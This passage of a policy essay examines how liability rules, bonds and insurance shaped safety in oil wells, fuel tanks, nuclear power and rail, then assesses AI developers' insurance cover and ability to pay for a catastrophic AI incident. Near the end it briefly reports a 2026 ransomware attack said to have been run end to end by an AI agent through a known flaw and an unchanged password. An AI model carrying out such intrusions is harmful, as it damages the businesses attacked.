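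The comparison does avoid a common problem in insurance research, which is separating the effect of insurance from differences in who chooses it. Yin and colleagues cite work by Wheelock and Wilson on Kansas banks, where members of a state deposit insurance scheme were more likely to fail than other banks. Insurance may have made the members reckless, or reckless banks may have been keener to join. Tank owners had no such choice. The state funds were so cheap that nearly all owners used them where they existed, and when Michigan closed its fund, careful and careless owners alike had to go to private insurers.

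The result from one state could still be due to chance, and Yin and colleagues call for others to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their own funds. Michigan has since returned to public coverage, and by 2016 it had a new state fund approved by EPA, according to the law firm GGTM Law (2016). The consultancy AKT Peerless attributes the fund's popularity partly to its financing, a fee of one cent a gallon that drivers in effect pay. If Yin and colleagues are right, Michigan's leak rate should have risen above that of comparable states that kept private insurance.

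### Moving the danger to smaller companies

The Texas and Michigan rules applied to small firms as well as large ones. Where the law imposes liability without requiring security, companies can move dangerous work to firms with few assets, as some oil shippers planned to do. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied this practice in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, for hazards that cause disease long after exposure. The delay gives a company plenty of time to reorganize before anyone sues.

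Ringleb and Wiggins studied how many small corporations entered different sectors of the American economy as liability rules changed in the early 1970s. They link the changes to substantial shifts in entry in the risky sectors, and Boyd's figure of a 20% increase in small corporations comes from their work. The main weakness is that nobody can tell from a count of companies whether more people fell ill. Small firms may also have entered risky sectors in the 1970s for reasons unrelated to liability, such as a general move towards contracting work out.

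By contrast, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of toxic releases across American states, finds that strict liability made releases both rarer and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier production processes, which supports the idea that dangerous work moves to firms with little to lose. They did not necessarily become more numerous, however, so the study casts some doubt on whether companies create new firms to do this work. The researchers find the reduction in releases only when they allow for the possibility that pollution affects whether a state adopts strict liability, as it might if the most polluted states were the quickest to toughen their laws.

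A bond makes it harder to escape liability through a small firm because that firm has to post one too, although a badly designed bond schedule can reward splitting a company up. In Texas, one company with 100 wells needs a $250,000 bond, while two companies with 50 wells each need $50,000 apiece, or $100,000 in total. Boomhower found that 1,175 of 10,489 Texas operators shared owners with at least one other operator. His main results hardly changed when he treated each family of companies as a single firm, but this does not rule out splitting through owners whose connections the state had failed to record.

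### From leaks to catastrophes

Researchers could detect these effects because leaks and violations are common. Suppose a security requirement cuts accidents by a quarter, about as much as water violations fell in Texas. If 112 accidents happened before the rule and 84 in an equal period afterwards, the difference would be twice its standard error, roughly the minimum that researchers accept as evidence. Michigan had well over 1,000 leaks a year in the early 1990s. In an industry with one catastrophe every ten years, researchers would need more than 2,000 years of records to detect the same effect.

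The harms were also small relative to the coverage. An average tank leak cost $125,000 to clean up, and the owner's policy paid up to $1 million, so the insurer bore nearly all of a typical loss and had good reason to price the risk accurately. Michigan therefore provides evidence about insurance that covers most of the harm, but much weaker evidence about how hard an insurer would work to prevent an accident costing 50 times its limit.

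Preventing ordinary leaks may well have prevented some disasters too. A leak that nobody fixes keeps growing and can eventually ruin a town's water supply, and replacing a rusty tank prevents both small and large leaks. This is a reasonable inference rather than a finding, because Yin and colleagues counted leaks without measuring their size.

The Texas bonds had a large effect even though they fell far short of the potential clean-up costs. That is encouraging for the use of partial security against catastrophes, but the bonds were large relative to the firms that responded. For the smallest producers, a $25,000 bond was about a year's revenue. For the biggest, with annual revenue of nearly $2.3 billion, a $250,000 bond would have been about an hour's revenue. The largest fifth of producers showed no clear increase in exit and no meaningful change in violations. A regulator would have to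 require a bond of about $10 billion to put a company with $10 billion of annual revenue in the position of the smallest Texas producers.

Driving out bad operators also works best when better ones can take over. Texas had thousands of producers, and the larger ones already had cleaner records. If only a few large companies carry out a dangerous activity, a bond may not drive any of them out, and if it does, the remaining companies may be no safer.

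In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers could do the most good where accidents are catastrophic and hurt people other than customers, because market pressure does little to prevent such accidents. Trout, who is affiliated with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also lists the frequency and predictability of losses among the factors that decide whether insurers achieve this. Michigan's insurers faced frequent and predictable losses. They could charge more for old steel tanks because thousands had already rusted through, and a new leak at a site helped them predict the next one.

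## What happened in industries whose worst accident exceeds the cover?

American utilities and reactor manufacturers were reluctant to enter the nuclear power business while one accident could expose them to enormous claims. Congress expected the worst accident to cost more than private insurers would cover, so in 1957 it passed the Price-Anderson Act to limit those claims and guarantee victims some money. It has renewed the Act several times, most recently until the end of 2065.

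### Who pays after a reactor accident

The Act makes a reactor's owner responsible for all the damages that courts award to the public for nuclear harm, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most legal defences, so victims don't have to prove the owner was careless. In return, the Act limits what the whole industry can owe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, enforces these rules. The table gives the amounts for 2025 from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

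| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Deferred premiums | The owners of all 95 participating reactors, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same owners, up to $7.9 million more for each reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes to pay | No set amount |

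The first layer covers a whole site, however many reactors it has. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes the $500 million as the most a policy will pay over the site's lifetime, although the insurers can restore the amount after a claim and generally have.

Owners pay the second layer only if an accident exhausts the first. They then owe the same amount for each reactor, whether or not it was involved in the accident. An owner whose only reactor caused the accident would pay about 1% of this layer, and its competitors would pay most of the rest. The layer therefore does little to punish the careless owner, but it gives the other owners a reason to care how that reactor is run.

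Victims might wait years for the money, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, and collecting the full amount at that rate would take nearly seven years. Some owners might also fail to pay. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 review by Congress's auditors, examined the cover for reactors owned by limited liability companies. A company whose only valuable asset is one reactor could struggle to pay for an accident elsewhere, and would struggle more if its own reactor had just been destroyed.

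The federal government originally promised $500 million on top of $60 million of private insurance. Deferred premiums gradually replaced that promise, and by late 1982 there were enough large reactors to make it unnecessary. The old arrangement still applies to reactors under 100 megawatts. Their total liability limit is $560 million, and their owners need at most $74 million of insurance. The government would pay the difference, so owners of small reactors have less at stake than owners of large ones. Other reactor owners would owe nothing after an accident at a small reactor.

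### How far the cover would go

The 2011 Fukushima accident is the obvious test of whether the $16.3 billion of American cover is enough. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public have passed $90 billion. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress prepared for the NRC, puts the damages above $200 billion in 2011 dollars. That figure appears to include cleaning up the plant itself, which Price-Anderson does not cover, so $90 billion is the fairer comparison. The American cover would have paid about 18% of that.

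Three reactors failed at Fukushima. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, because reactor owners would owe the deferred premium three times. That would be just over half of $90 billion, but each owner would have to pay almost $500 million per reactor.

Other countries require much less. In 2019, private cover for an accident was about $1.1 billion in Japan, $786 million in France, $631 million in Canada and $48 million in China, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. Japanese law set no limit on what Fukushima's owner, Tokyo Electric, had to pay, but the company could not have paid $90 billion without failing. The Japanese government lent it money and took control of it in 2012, leaving the state with much of the loss.

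Arceneaux and colleagues accept that an American accident could exceed the cover too. In a 2015 exercise in South Carolina, officials worked through the recovery from an imaginary accident, and some participants noticed that the money might run out before every class of victim was compensated. The NRC's draft plan put the evacuation costs of state and local governments near the bottom of the list for payment and made no provision for homeowners whose houses lost value.

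Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because operators don't pay for the risk above it. Economists have estimated the subsidy as the expected yearly loss that each reactor's owner avoids because of the limit. In 1990, Dubin and Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Heyes and Liston-Heyes reworked their calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000.

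The estimates differ so much mainly because nobody knows how often a catastrophic accident will happen or how bad it might be. Arceneaux and colleagues report a 5% chance of core damage somewhere in the country over ten years, or about one accident per 19,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Insurers once seemed to expect accidents far more often. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums a rate of one serious accident per 400 reactor-years.

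Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of these accidents would do $100 billion of harm to the public. The limit would then leave about $84 billion of each such loss unpaid. The expected unpaid loss per reactor is about $450,000 a year at the NRC's accident rate and about $21 million at the insurers' rate. Changing only the accident rate, which is uncertain, reproduces almost the whole range of published estimates.

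The size of the worst accident is just as uncertain. If nuclear losses have a tail exponent below 1, as Wheatley and colleagues estimated, the subsidy is infinite unless economists assume a maximum loss. They must also assume what would happen without the Act. An owner worth $10 billion could pay only $10 billion even if its liability were unlimited, so repealing the limit would not make it bear the full $90 billion.

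### Inspectors, competitors and regulators

American reactor owners have more to lose than their payments under Price-Anderson. In 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the cleanup cost about $973 million and took around 12 years. The plant's owners also lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for only a few months.

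An owner therefore has a strong financial reason to prevent a meltdown even if it never expects to pay for harm to the public. It has much less reason to pay for a stronger containment building or a better evacuation plan, because these only limit the damage. In the United States, federal rules require containment and emergency planning, and at Three Mile Island the containment held back nearly all the dangerous radioactive material.

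American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer, had 23 member companies in 2019 and has no competitors. Its engineers inspect reactors, make recommendations and help set the premium. The pool says they also review operating events and planned modifications. They give each site an engineering rating, and a bad rating adds a surcharge. Trout reports that the ratings correlate with the NRC's assessments and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. The ratings evidently reflect something about a site's safety, but the correlations can't show whether the insurers find dangers that other inspectors miss. The pool's *Engineering for Safety* describes its inspections as a supplement to those of the regulator and the industry.

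Premiums are small by the industry's standards. They averaged about $1.5 million a site in 2025, or roughly $85 million a year for all operating sites. Even if the pool spent all of that on inspections, it would spend less than a tenth of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's yearly budget of more than $900 million. The pool can lose only $500 million on a site, so it would save nothing by reducing a $90 billion accident to a $10 billion one.

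Reactor owners insure their own plants through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring cover for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged reactor. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site, and only NEIL provides it. A careless member can cost the others a great deal, because NEIL can demand up to ten times each member's annual premium after heavy losses, though it has never done so, according to the credit-rating agency AM Best. NEIL requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral, and it employs nuclear engineers to help them prevent losses. It also reinsured 27% of the liability pool's exposure in 2019, so the owners carry part of what looks like outside insurance.

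The industry also inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which operators founded after Three Mile Island. Its teams visit plants, compare their performance and pass on good practice. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO.

The NRC can go further than any of these bodies because it can shut a plant down. From 1988 it asked every owner to check its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and many of those found were cheap to fix. It also has a separate computer model of the risk at each plant. In 2019 its inspectors recorded 422 findings, more than 99% of them of very low significance.

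### Did insurance make reactors safer?

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that nuclear insurance was a success and a model for AI. Ordinary insurers often neglect safety research because competitors would benefit for free. They also hesitate to make demands that might drive customers away. A pool with a monopoly on compulsory cover has neither problem. Its clients can't leave for a more lenient insurer. It can study how accidents happen, share what it learns with every plant and lobby for stricter rules.

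Trout also points to INPO's influence. In one case, INPO took warnings that a utility's managers had ignored to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer both lost their jobs. A mutual insurer supports that influence because it can make INPO membership a condition of cover. Trout lists the constant threat of government action among the reasons the industry's self-regulation worked, and does not claim that insurance can replace regulation.

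The timing makes it difficult to give liability insurance much of the credit. Price-Anderson had been in force for 22 years when Three Mile Island melted down. The major changes came afterwards, when INPO began its reviews, the NRC tightened its rules and owners had to insure against the cost of cleaning up their own plants. These changes came within a few years of each other and affected every reactor in the country, so there was no unaffected group to compare with the rest, as Illinois could be compared with Michigan. The deferred premiums had also begun only a few years before the accident, and may have given owners another reason to support INPO.

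Trout's evidence on pricing is better, but it is about a different question. A 1975 government report put the chance of a serious accident at one in 20,000 reactor-years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the much higher rate implied by insurers' premiums was closer to the truth. This suggests that insurers were usefully sceptical of official estimates at the time. But premiums also cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so they can imply a higher accident rate than insurers expect.

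The later record suggests that the old accident rate is too high for today's reactors. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. At one accident per 400 reactor-years, there should have been about 11. Either reactors became much safer, the premiums were always too high for the actual risk, or both.

We can learn far less from this record about accidents on the scale of Fukushima. If each reactor had a one in 5,000 chance of such an accident each year, the country would average about one every 50 years, but there would still be a 41% chance of seeing none in 4,500 reactor-years. If reactors were ten times safer, that chance would be 91%. The absence of a disaster is therefore only about twice as likely with the safer reactors, and we can't tell from it which of the many inspectors deserves the credit.

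A near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows that several sets of inspectors can all overlook the same serious problem. In 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the cooling water. Throughout that time, the plant was insured, and both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations were checking it. This one failure doesn't prove that the system is useless.

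It is also unclear how confident the insurers have become. Arceneaux and colleagues report that the pool's members kept 66% of each policy's risk in 2019, up from 31% in 1998. Trout takes insurers' growing share of the risk as a sign that they are becoming more confident in their underwriting. But the pool's maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, fell from $546 million in 1957 to $450 million in 2019. Some insurers left the pool after the September 11 attacks, and one left after Fukushima. Insurers seem comfortable with the first half-billion dollars of the risk, but they have not taken on much more in six decades of operation.

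Insurance probably contributed something to nuclear safety, mainly by paying for another set of engineers to inspect each plant and by helping the industry discipline its members. But a powerful regulator also oversaw the plants, and the industry feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. The American record is therefore not evidence that insurance would have achieved the same results without the regulator and that fear.

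### Deepwater Horizon

No American nuclear accident has exceeded even the first layer of insurance. In the oil industry, one accident caused losses many times the legal limit on liability. On 20 April 2010, a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

The Oil Pollution Act required BP to pay the whole cost of removing the oil, but limited its liability for other damage, such as lost income and harm to wildlife, to $75 million. The Act also required financial security of only $35 million to $150 million for an offshore well. If a company could not or would not pay, victims could claim from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. The fund, which got its money from a small tax on each barrel of oil, could spend no more than $1 billion on one spill. The tax, like the fees for Michigan's old tank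 fund, was the same for careful and careless companies.

By early 2018 BP put its total cost at about $65 billion before tax, including clean-up, compensation and fines, which is more than 800 times the $75 million limit. A settlement with the federal government and five Gulf states alone came to about $20.8 billion.

BP had both legal and commercial reasons to pay more than the liability limit. The limit did not cover fines, and it did not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. A judge later found that BP had been grossly negligent. BP waived the limit within months of the accident, while it was under intense political pressure and still wanted to drill in American waters.

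BP could pay because it was so large. Before the accident, investors valued it at around $180 billion, and it had made a profit of about $17 billion in 2009. It suspended its dividend for three quarters, sold around $38 billion of assets and spread some of the settlement payments over many years. Its partners in the well contributed about $5 billion. BP's main insurer was its own captive, which covered at most $700 million, so nearly all the money came from BP's shareholders.

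BP therefore had as much at stake as the standard model requires, and the accident happened anyway. The presidential commission that investigated the blowout found that several decisions behind it had saved time and money while adding to the risk. One possible explanation is that the people who made these decisions would not personally lose $65 billion. Another is that BP did not expect to pay so much, since the law seemed to limit most of its liability for damages. The case shows that having enough to lose does not guarantee care, but we can't infer from it how many other blowouts the fear of such losses has prevented.

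If a company worth $5 billion had drilled the same well, it would have gone bankrupt with most of the bill unpaid. The trust fund could have added $1 billion. The federal government has since raised the $75 million limit for inflation, to about $168 million in 2023, but that is still a small fraction of the cost of a major blowout.

### Lac-Mégantic

The next case involved a much smaller company, the Montreal, Maine and Atlantic Railway. On 6 July 2013, one of its trains, left unattended, rolled down a slope into the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. Most of the 72 tank cars of crude oil derailed, and the explosions and fire killed 47 people and destroyed much of the town centre.

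The railway had C$25 million of liability insurance. Canadian law at the time set no fixed minimum for a railway carrying oil, and a federal agency decided case by case whether the cover was adequate. Quebec alone later claimed more than C$400 million for its costs. The railway filed for bankruptcy about a month after the accident, and its remaining business sold for less than US$20 million.

Victims and governments recovered more than that only because other companies had been involved. About 25 companies that had not been running the train, including oil companies and firms that owned or had built the tank cars, paid most of a settlement fund of about C$450 million in exchange for protection from further lawsuits.

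Simple precautions could have prevented the accident. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the engineer had set hand brakes on only seven vehicles, when a train of that weight needed at least 17 on that slope. The air brakes should have helped to hold the train, but they lost pressure after firefighters shut down a locomotive that had caught fire. The board also criticised the railway's poor maintenance, training and safety management, and the government's weak supervision of the railway.

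The railway looks like a company with too little to lose, but the theory doesn't fully explain what went wrong. Setting ten more hand brakes would have cost almost nothing, and even a very small company should take precautions that cheap. Having little to lose could more easily explain why the railway spent too little on maintenance and training, which cost more and might have prevented the engine fire or the engineer's mistake.

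A 2015 Canadian law requires railways to have between C$25 million and C$1 billion of insurance, depending on what they carry and how much of it. A railway that causes a crude oil accident is liable up to its required insurance, whether or not it was at fault. A new fund, financed by a levy on shippers of C$1.65 per tonne of crude oil, covers losses above that amount. A smaller railway carrying crude generally needs C$100 million or C$250 million of insurance. Even C$250 million would have covered little more than half of the Lac-Mégantic settlement.

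### When the limit matters

| | BP | Montreal, Maine and Atlantic |
|---|---|---|
| Liability limit or insurance | $75 million limit on most damages | C$25 million of insurance |
| Approximate cost | $65 billion | More than C$450 million |
| Approximate value of the company | $180 billion before the accident | Under US$20 million after it |
| Who paid most of the cost | BP's shareholders | Other companies and governments |

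If the United States had made BP post a $1 billion bond, BP would have had almost exactly the same amount to lose, because its shareholders were already going to pay the whole bill. The bond would have changed only how quickly some of the money was available. The Oil Pollution Act's low liability limit also mattered little in the end, because it stopped protecting the company.

Security could have made a large difference for the railway. A C$250 million policy would have provided ten times as much insurance money and given the insurer much more reason to inspect the brakes and locomotives. The premium might also have put a dangerous railway out of business. The railway's sale price probably understates its value before the accident, but even several times that price would have covered only a small part of the harm.

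The law can limit what even a rich reactor owner has to lose. The Oil Pollution Act lifts its liability limit for gross negligence, but the Price-Anderson Act has no such exception. A utility worth $100 billion that caused a $90 billion nuclear accident could lose its plant, its reputation and up to $166 million for each reactor it owned, but victims could not claim the rest of its wealth.

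## How much security do AI developers have, and how much can they buy?

In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published the registration statement for its initial public offering (IPO). US securities law requires companies to describe the main risks to their business in this document. Anthropic warned that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. In another passage, quoted in the National Law Review, it said it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all.

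Companies have a reason to be gloomy in this part of a filing, because shareholders can sue them over dangers they leave out. Risks fill 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and long lists are common in such documents. But George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, makes the same point in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story. He says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but nobody sells that much.

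OpenAI has published no equivalent document. It announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a registration statement (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In August, its finance chief told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Until OpenAI publishes the filing, outsiders have to rely on press reports about its insurance.

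### The cover on sale

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites unnamed Financial Times sources who said that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in October 2025. That would cover 1.5% of a $20 billion liability, or 0.3% of a $100 billion one. OpenAI was also considering self-insuring by setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. Like a captive insurer, this would put more money at stake only if the money would otherwise have left the company. Anthropic was already using its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times the size of OpenAI's reported AI cover.

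The $300 million figure is a year old, and OpenAI may have bought more cover since. But individual policies are still small. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers at most $50 million for errors by AI models. Companies often combine policies from several insurers, with each policy paying once the previous one has reached its limit. A developer would need 20 policies of $50 million to reach $1 billion of cover and 2,000 to reach $100 billion.

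Some of these policies also cover losses very different from a catastrophe. Since 2018, Munich Re's product has mainly insured against model drift, a decline in a model's accuracy as conditions change, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes AI policies that cover only a listed model used for its stated purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the policyholder can't explain. Anthropic concedes in its filing that developers can't fully control what a model does. An insurer could try to cite a black-box exclusion to avoid paying for the kind of accident that most worries regulators.

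Developers also have ordinary liability and cyber policies, which may pay for some AI accidents because they don't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and the broker Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers bear. Silent cover may compensate victims, but it does little to deter because its price doesn't reflect the danger.

Insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from general liability coverage. Since January 2026, the standard form in most of the United States has given them that option. By the middle of the year they had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. A filing allows an insurer to use the wording but doesn't require it, so the number of policies that contain it may be much lower. Artzt and deVadoss's *Agentic AI and the law* says that most large insurers have adopted the exclusion or something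 broader, while Bloomberg Law says its use has been limited so far. AIG says it adopts the standard forms automatically, which suggests that many of the filings are routine.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to seek cover elsewhere. This is unsurprising, since Marsh negotiates for buyers. The exclusions mostly appear in policies for businesses that use AI, but they also matter for developers. If a hospital's insurer won't pay for harm that an AI system did to patients, the patients have more reason to sue the company that made the system.

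### Where the $100 billion estimate comes from

So far, insurers have paid little for AI accidents. Allianz Commercial, which insures large companies, is tracking claims worth millions of euros each and expects that such cases could cost the whole industry about $100 million, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). The cases include accidents involving allegedly defective vehicle safety systems and lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. Based on current claims, AI would not be among the 20 largest causes of loss for commercial insurers. Allianz warns that some AI losses go unnoticed because insurers record them as cyber or product liability claims.

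The best-known estimate of a catastrophic loss comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It describes an AI catastrophe that does about $100 billion of direct damage. The wider cost could reach trillions of dollars if insurers then withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI and investors left the industry.

The $100 billion is a scenario, as Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to test it against. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges that the exact mechanism is hard to predict and leaves detailed scenarios to future research. It relies for the wider cost on a comparison with the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost about $150 billion in today's money. Lost lives and property made up only $56 billion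 of that. Fear kept customers away from many businesses, and insurers pulled back, which made the downturn worse.

That comparison supports the idea that indirect losses can exceed direct ones, but not a total in the trillions. The 2001 attacks cost about 2.7 times the direct loss in total. At the same ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would lead to a total of about $270 billion. For the total to reach $2 trillion, indirect losses would have to be 19 times the direct damage, compared with about 1.7 times in 2001. A collapse in AI investment might cause losses that large, but the 2001 figures don't show that it would.

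AIUC has a commercial interest in a large number because it insures AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) and certifies their safety. According to Fortune (2025), its chief executive, Rune Kvist, worked at Anthropic, and his co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, was chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for developers. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the report. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the insurance industry think such warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

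The number is still plausible for a widespread cyberattack, since it is at the low end of the $100–250 billion that Henderson and colleagues estimated for a rare cyber event. Both figures are rough, and neither is an estimate of how often an AI developer would cause such an event.

A developer would also owe less than the total damage. Victims would have to prove that the developer's model caused their losses, and a court might divide the blame among the developer, the business that used the model and any criminal who misused it. American courts generally don't award damages for purely financial losses from someone else's accident, such as a shop's lost sales when customers stay at home. The developer would therefore not have to pay for most of the trillions in wider losses, even if it had the money.

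### Could the developers pay?

A developer with little insurance may still be able to pay for harm from its own assets. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* tests whether developers are judgment-proof, using balance-sheet figures from mid-2025 to assess how a $20 billion liability would affect them. Those figures are now badly out of date for Anthropic, which investors valued at $183 billion in September 2025 and at roughly ten times as much on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading.

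| What Anthropic has | Amount | $20 billion liability as a share | $100 billion liability as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026 | $132 billion | 15% | 76% |
| The same, plus money from the November share sales | $237 billion | 8% | 42% |
| The same, minus payments due within 12 months | $167 billion | 12% | 60% |
| Market value after the first day of trading | $1,800 billion | 1% | 6% |

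The cash and the payments due come from the amended filing, as summarised in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The second row adds the $79.4 billion that Anthropic expected from the IPO, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and $26 billion from a private sale of shares to other technology companies. That row excludes what the company has earned and spent since September. The market value, from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*, appears to include shares that employees have yet to receive.

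Anthropic easily passes the $20 billion test. On paper, it could even pay $100 billion in cash, but it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing. Many of these contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the computers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the filing, puts the company's credit rating at BB+, one notch below investment grade. The American reactor owners' mutual insurer would require collateral from a member with that rating.

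Whether victims would be paid depends on whether the business survived. Suppose a disaster did $100 billion of harm and cut Anthropic's market value by 90%. The shares would still be worth $180 billion, and shareholders would probably rather raise money to pay the victims than lose the company. BP's shareholders paid for Deepwater Horizon for much the same reason.

A disaster might instead lead governments to shut down Anthropic's models or customers to abandon them. Revenue would stop, but the suppliers' claims would remain. In a bankruptcy, victims and suppliers would generally share what was left in proportion to their claims. If Anthropic still had all $237 billion of its cash and suppliers could claim the full $895 billion, victims would receive only about $24 billion of their $100 billion. Suppliers could probably reduce their claims by renting much of the computing capacity to someone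 else. If that cut the claims by two-thirds, victims would get about $60 billion.

If a disaster destroyed Anthropic, its shareholders would lose $1.8 trillion, even if the victims collected less than $100 billion. Anthropic is therefore not judgment-proof in the sense that matters for preventing a $100 billion disaster, because its owners stand to lose far more than the harm done. But they have much less reason to limit the damage from a disaster large enough to destroy the company.

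This incentive also depends on investors' optimism. Anthropic's value rests on rapid growth. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on its IPO, projects that revenue will rise from $53 billion in 2026 to $636 billion in 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. If growth stopped, Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing it had contracted for, and its shares might be worth very little. The owners would then have less to lose from an accident just when the company was under the most pressure to cut costs or take risks.

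OpenAI looks similar by value. Investors recently valued it at about $1.3 trillion, so a $20 billion liability would be about 1.5% of its value. But outsiders know much less about what it could pay. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that it had no debt and spent $46 million on equipment and other capital in a quarter. Low debt leaves fewer lenders to compete with victims for its assets, but such low spending suggests that other companies own most of the data centres it uses. Without published accounts, a regulator can't easily tell how much cash it could produce in a year or how much it has promised to suppliers.

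Large technology groups can pay more reliably because their other businesses would keep earning money. Google's parent, Alphabet, earned about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so a $20 billion liability would cost it about ten weeks' profit. It could probably survive a $100 billion liability, about a year's profit, but victims could collect that much only if they could sue the parent company and not just a subsidiary with few assets.

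Two of these groups, Amazon and Google, each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the IPO price. A catastrophe at Anthropic could wipe out both stakes, which gives the two companies a strong interest in its safety. But as shareholders they would owe the victims nothing, so Anthropic's wealthiest backers strengthen deterrence without increasing the money available for compensation.

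Small developers are much closer to the judgment-proof firms of the standard model. A start-up with $100 million could pay 0.5% of a $20 billion liability. A $50 million policy would add substantially to what it could pay, as a $25,000 bond did for a small Texas oil producer. Many start-ups build products on a larger developer's model, and their contract with that developer may determine which of the two pays when a customer sues. But the contract doesn't bind bystanders. If the start-up can't pay, bystanders hurt by its product will seek compensation from the larger developer, even if the contract assigned the loss to the start-up.

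### Why insurers sell so little

The insurance industry as a whole could absorb a $100 billion loss. Verisk, which models disasters for insurers, estimates that insured catastrophe losses worldwide average $171 billion a year. Insurers can pay this because a great many property owners pay premiums, and an earthquake in Japan doesn't make a hurricane in Florida more likely. The far smaller cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion last year, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, so a $100 billion event would equal almost seven years of its income.

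AI accidents could strike many policyholders at once, because businesses in every industry rely on the same few models and cloud providers. Artzt and deVadoss describe a July 2026 ransomware attack that the security firm Sysdig says an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent got in through a known software flaw and a password that nobody had changed. Thousands of companies have similar weaknesses, and an attacker could run copies of the agent against all of them on the same day.

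To see why this raises the price, suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay $10 million and have a 1% chance of a claim in any year. The insurer wants enough money to pay every claim in at least 999 years out of 1,000, and investors want 8% a year on the capital they put at risk.

| | Claims are independent | All 1,000 claims come together |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
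| Money needed to pay in 999 years out of 1,000 | $210 million | $10 billion |
| Capital needed beyond average claims | $110 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $9 million | $792 million |
| Premiums needed | $109 million | $892 million |

The average claims are the same, but the second insurer must charge about eight times as much. A single policy with a $10 billion limit for one developer would need as much capital as the second column shows, unless investors could spread the risk across enough unrelated business. Anthropic could afford the $892 million premium, under 2% of its projected 2026 revenue. But it might reasonably prefer to keep a risk that costs $100 million a year on average, especially since it has the cash.

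Insurers also don't know whether the 1% is right. If the true chance were 5%, average claims would be $500 million a year, and a premium of $892 million would no longer cover the cost of the capital. Unlike Michigan's fuel-tank insurers, AI insurers have few claims to learn from and no catastrophic ones. Developers replace their models every few months, so an insurer may learn how dangerous a model was only after the developer has replaced it.

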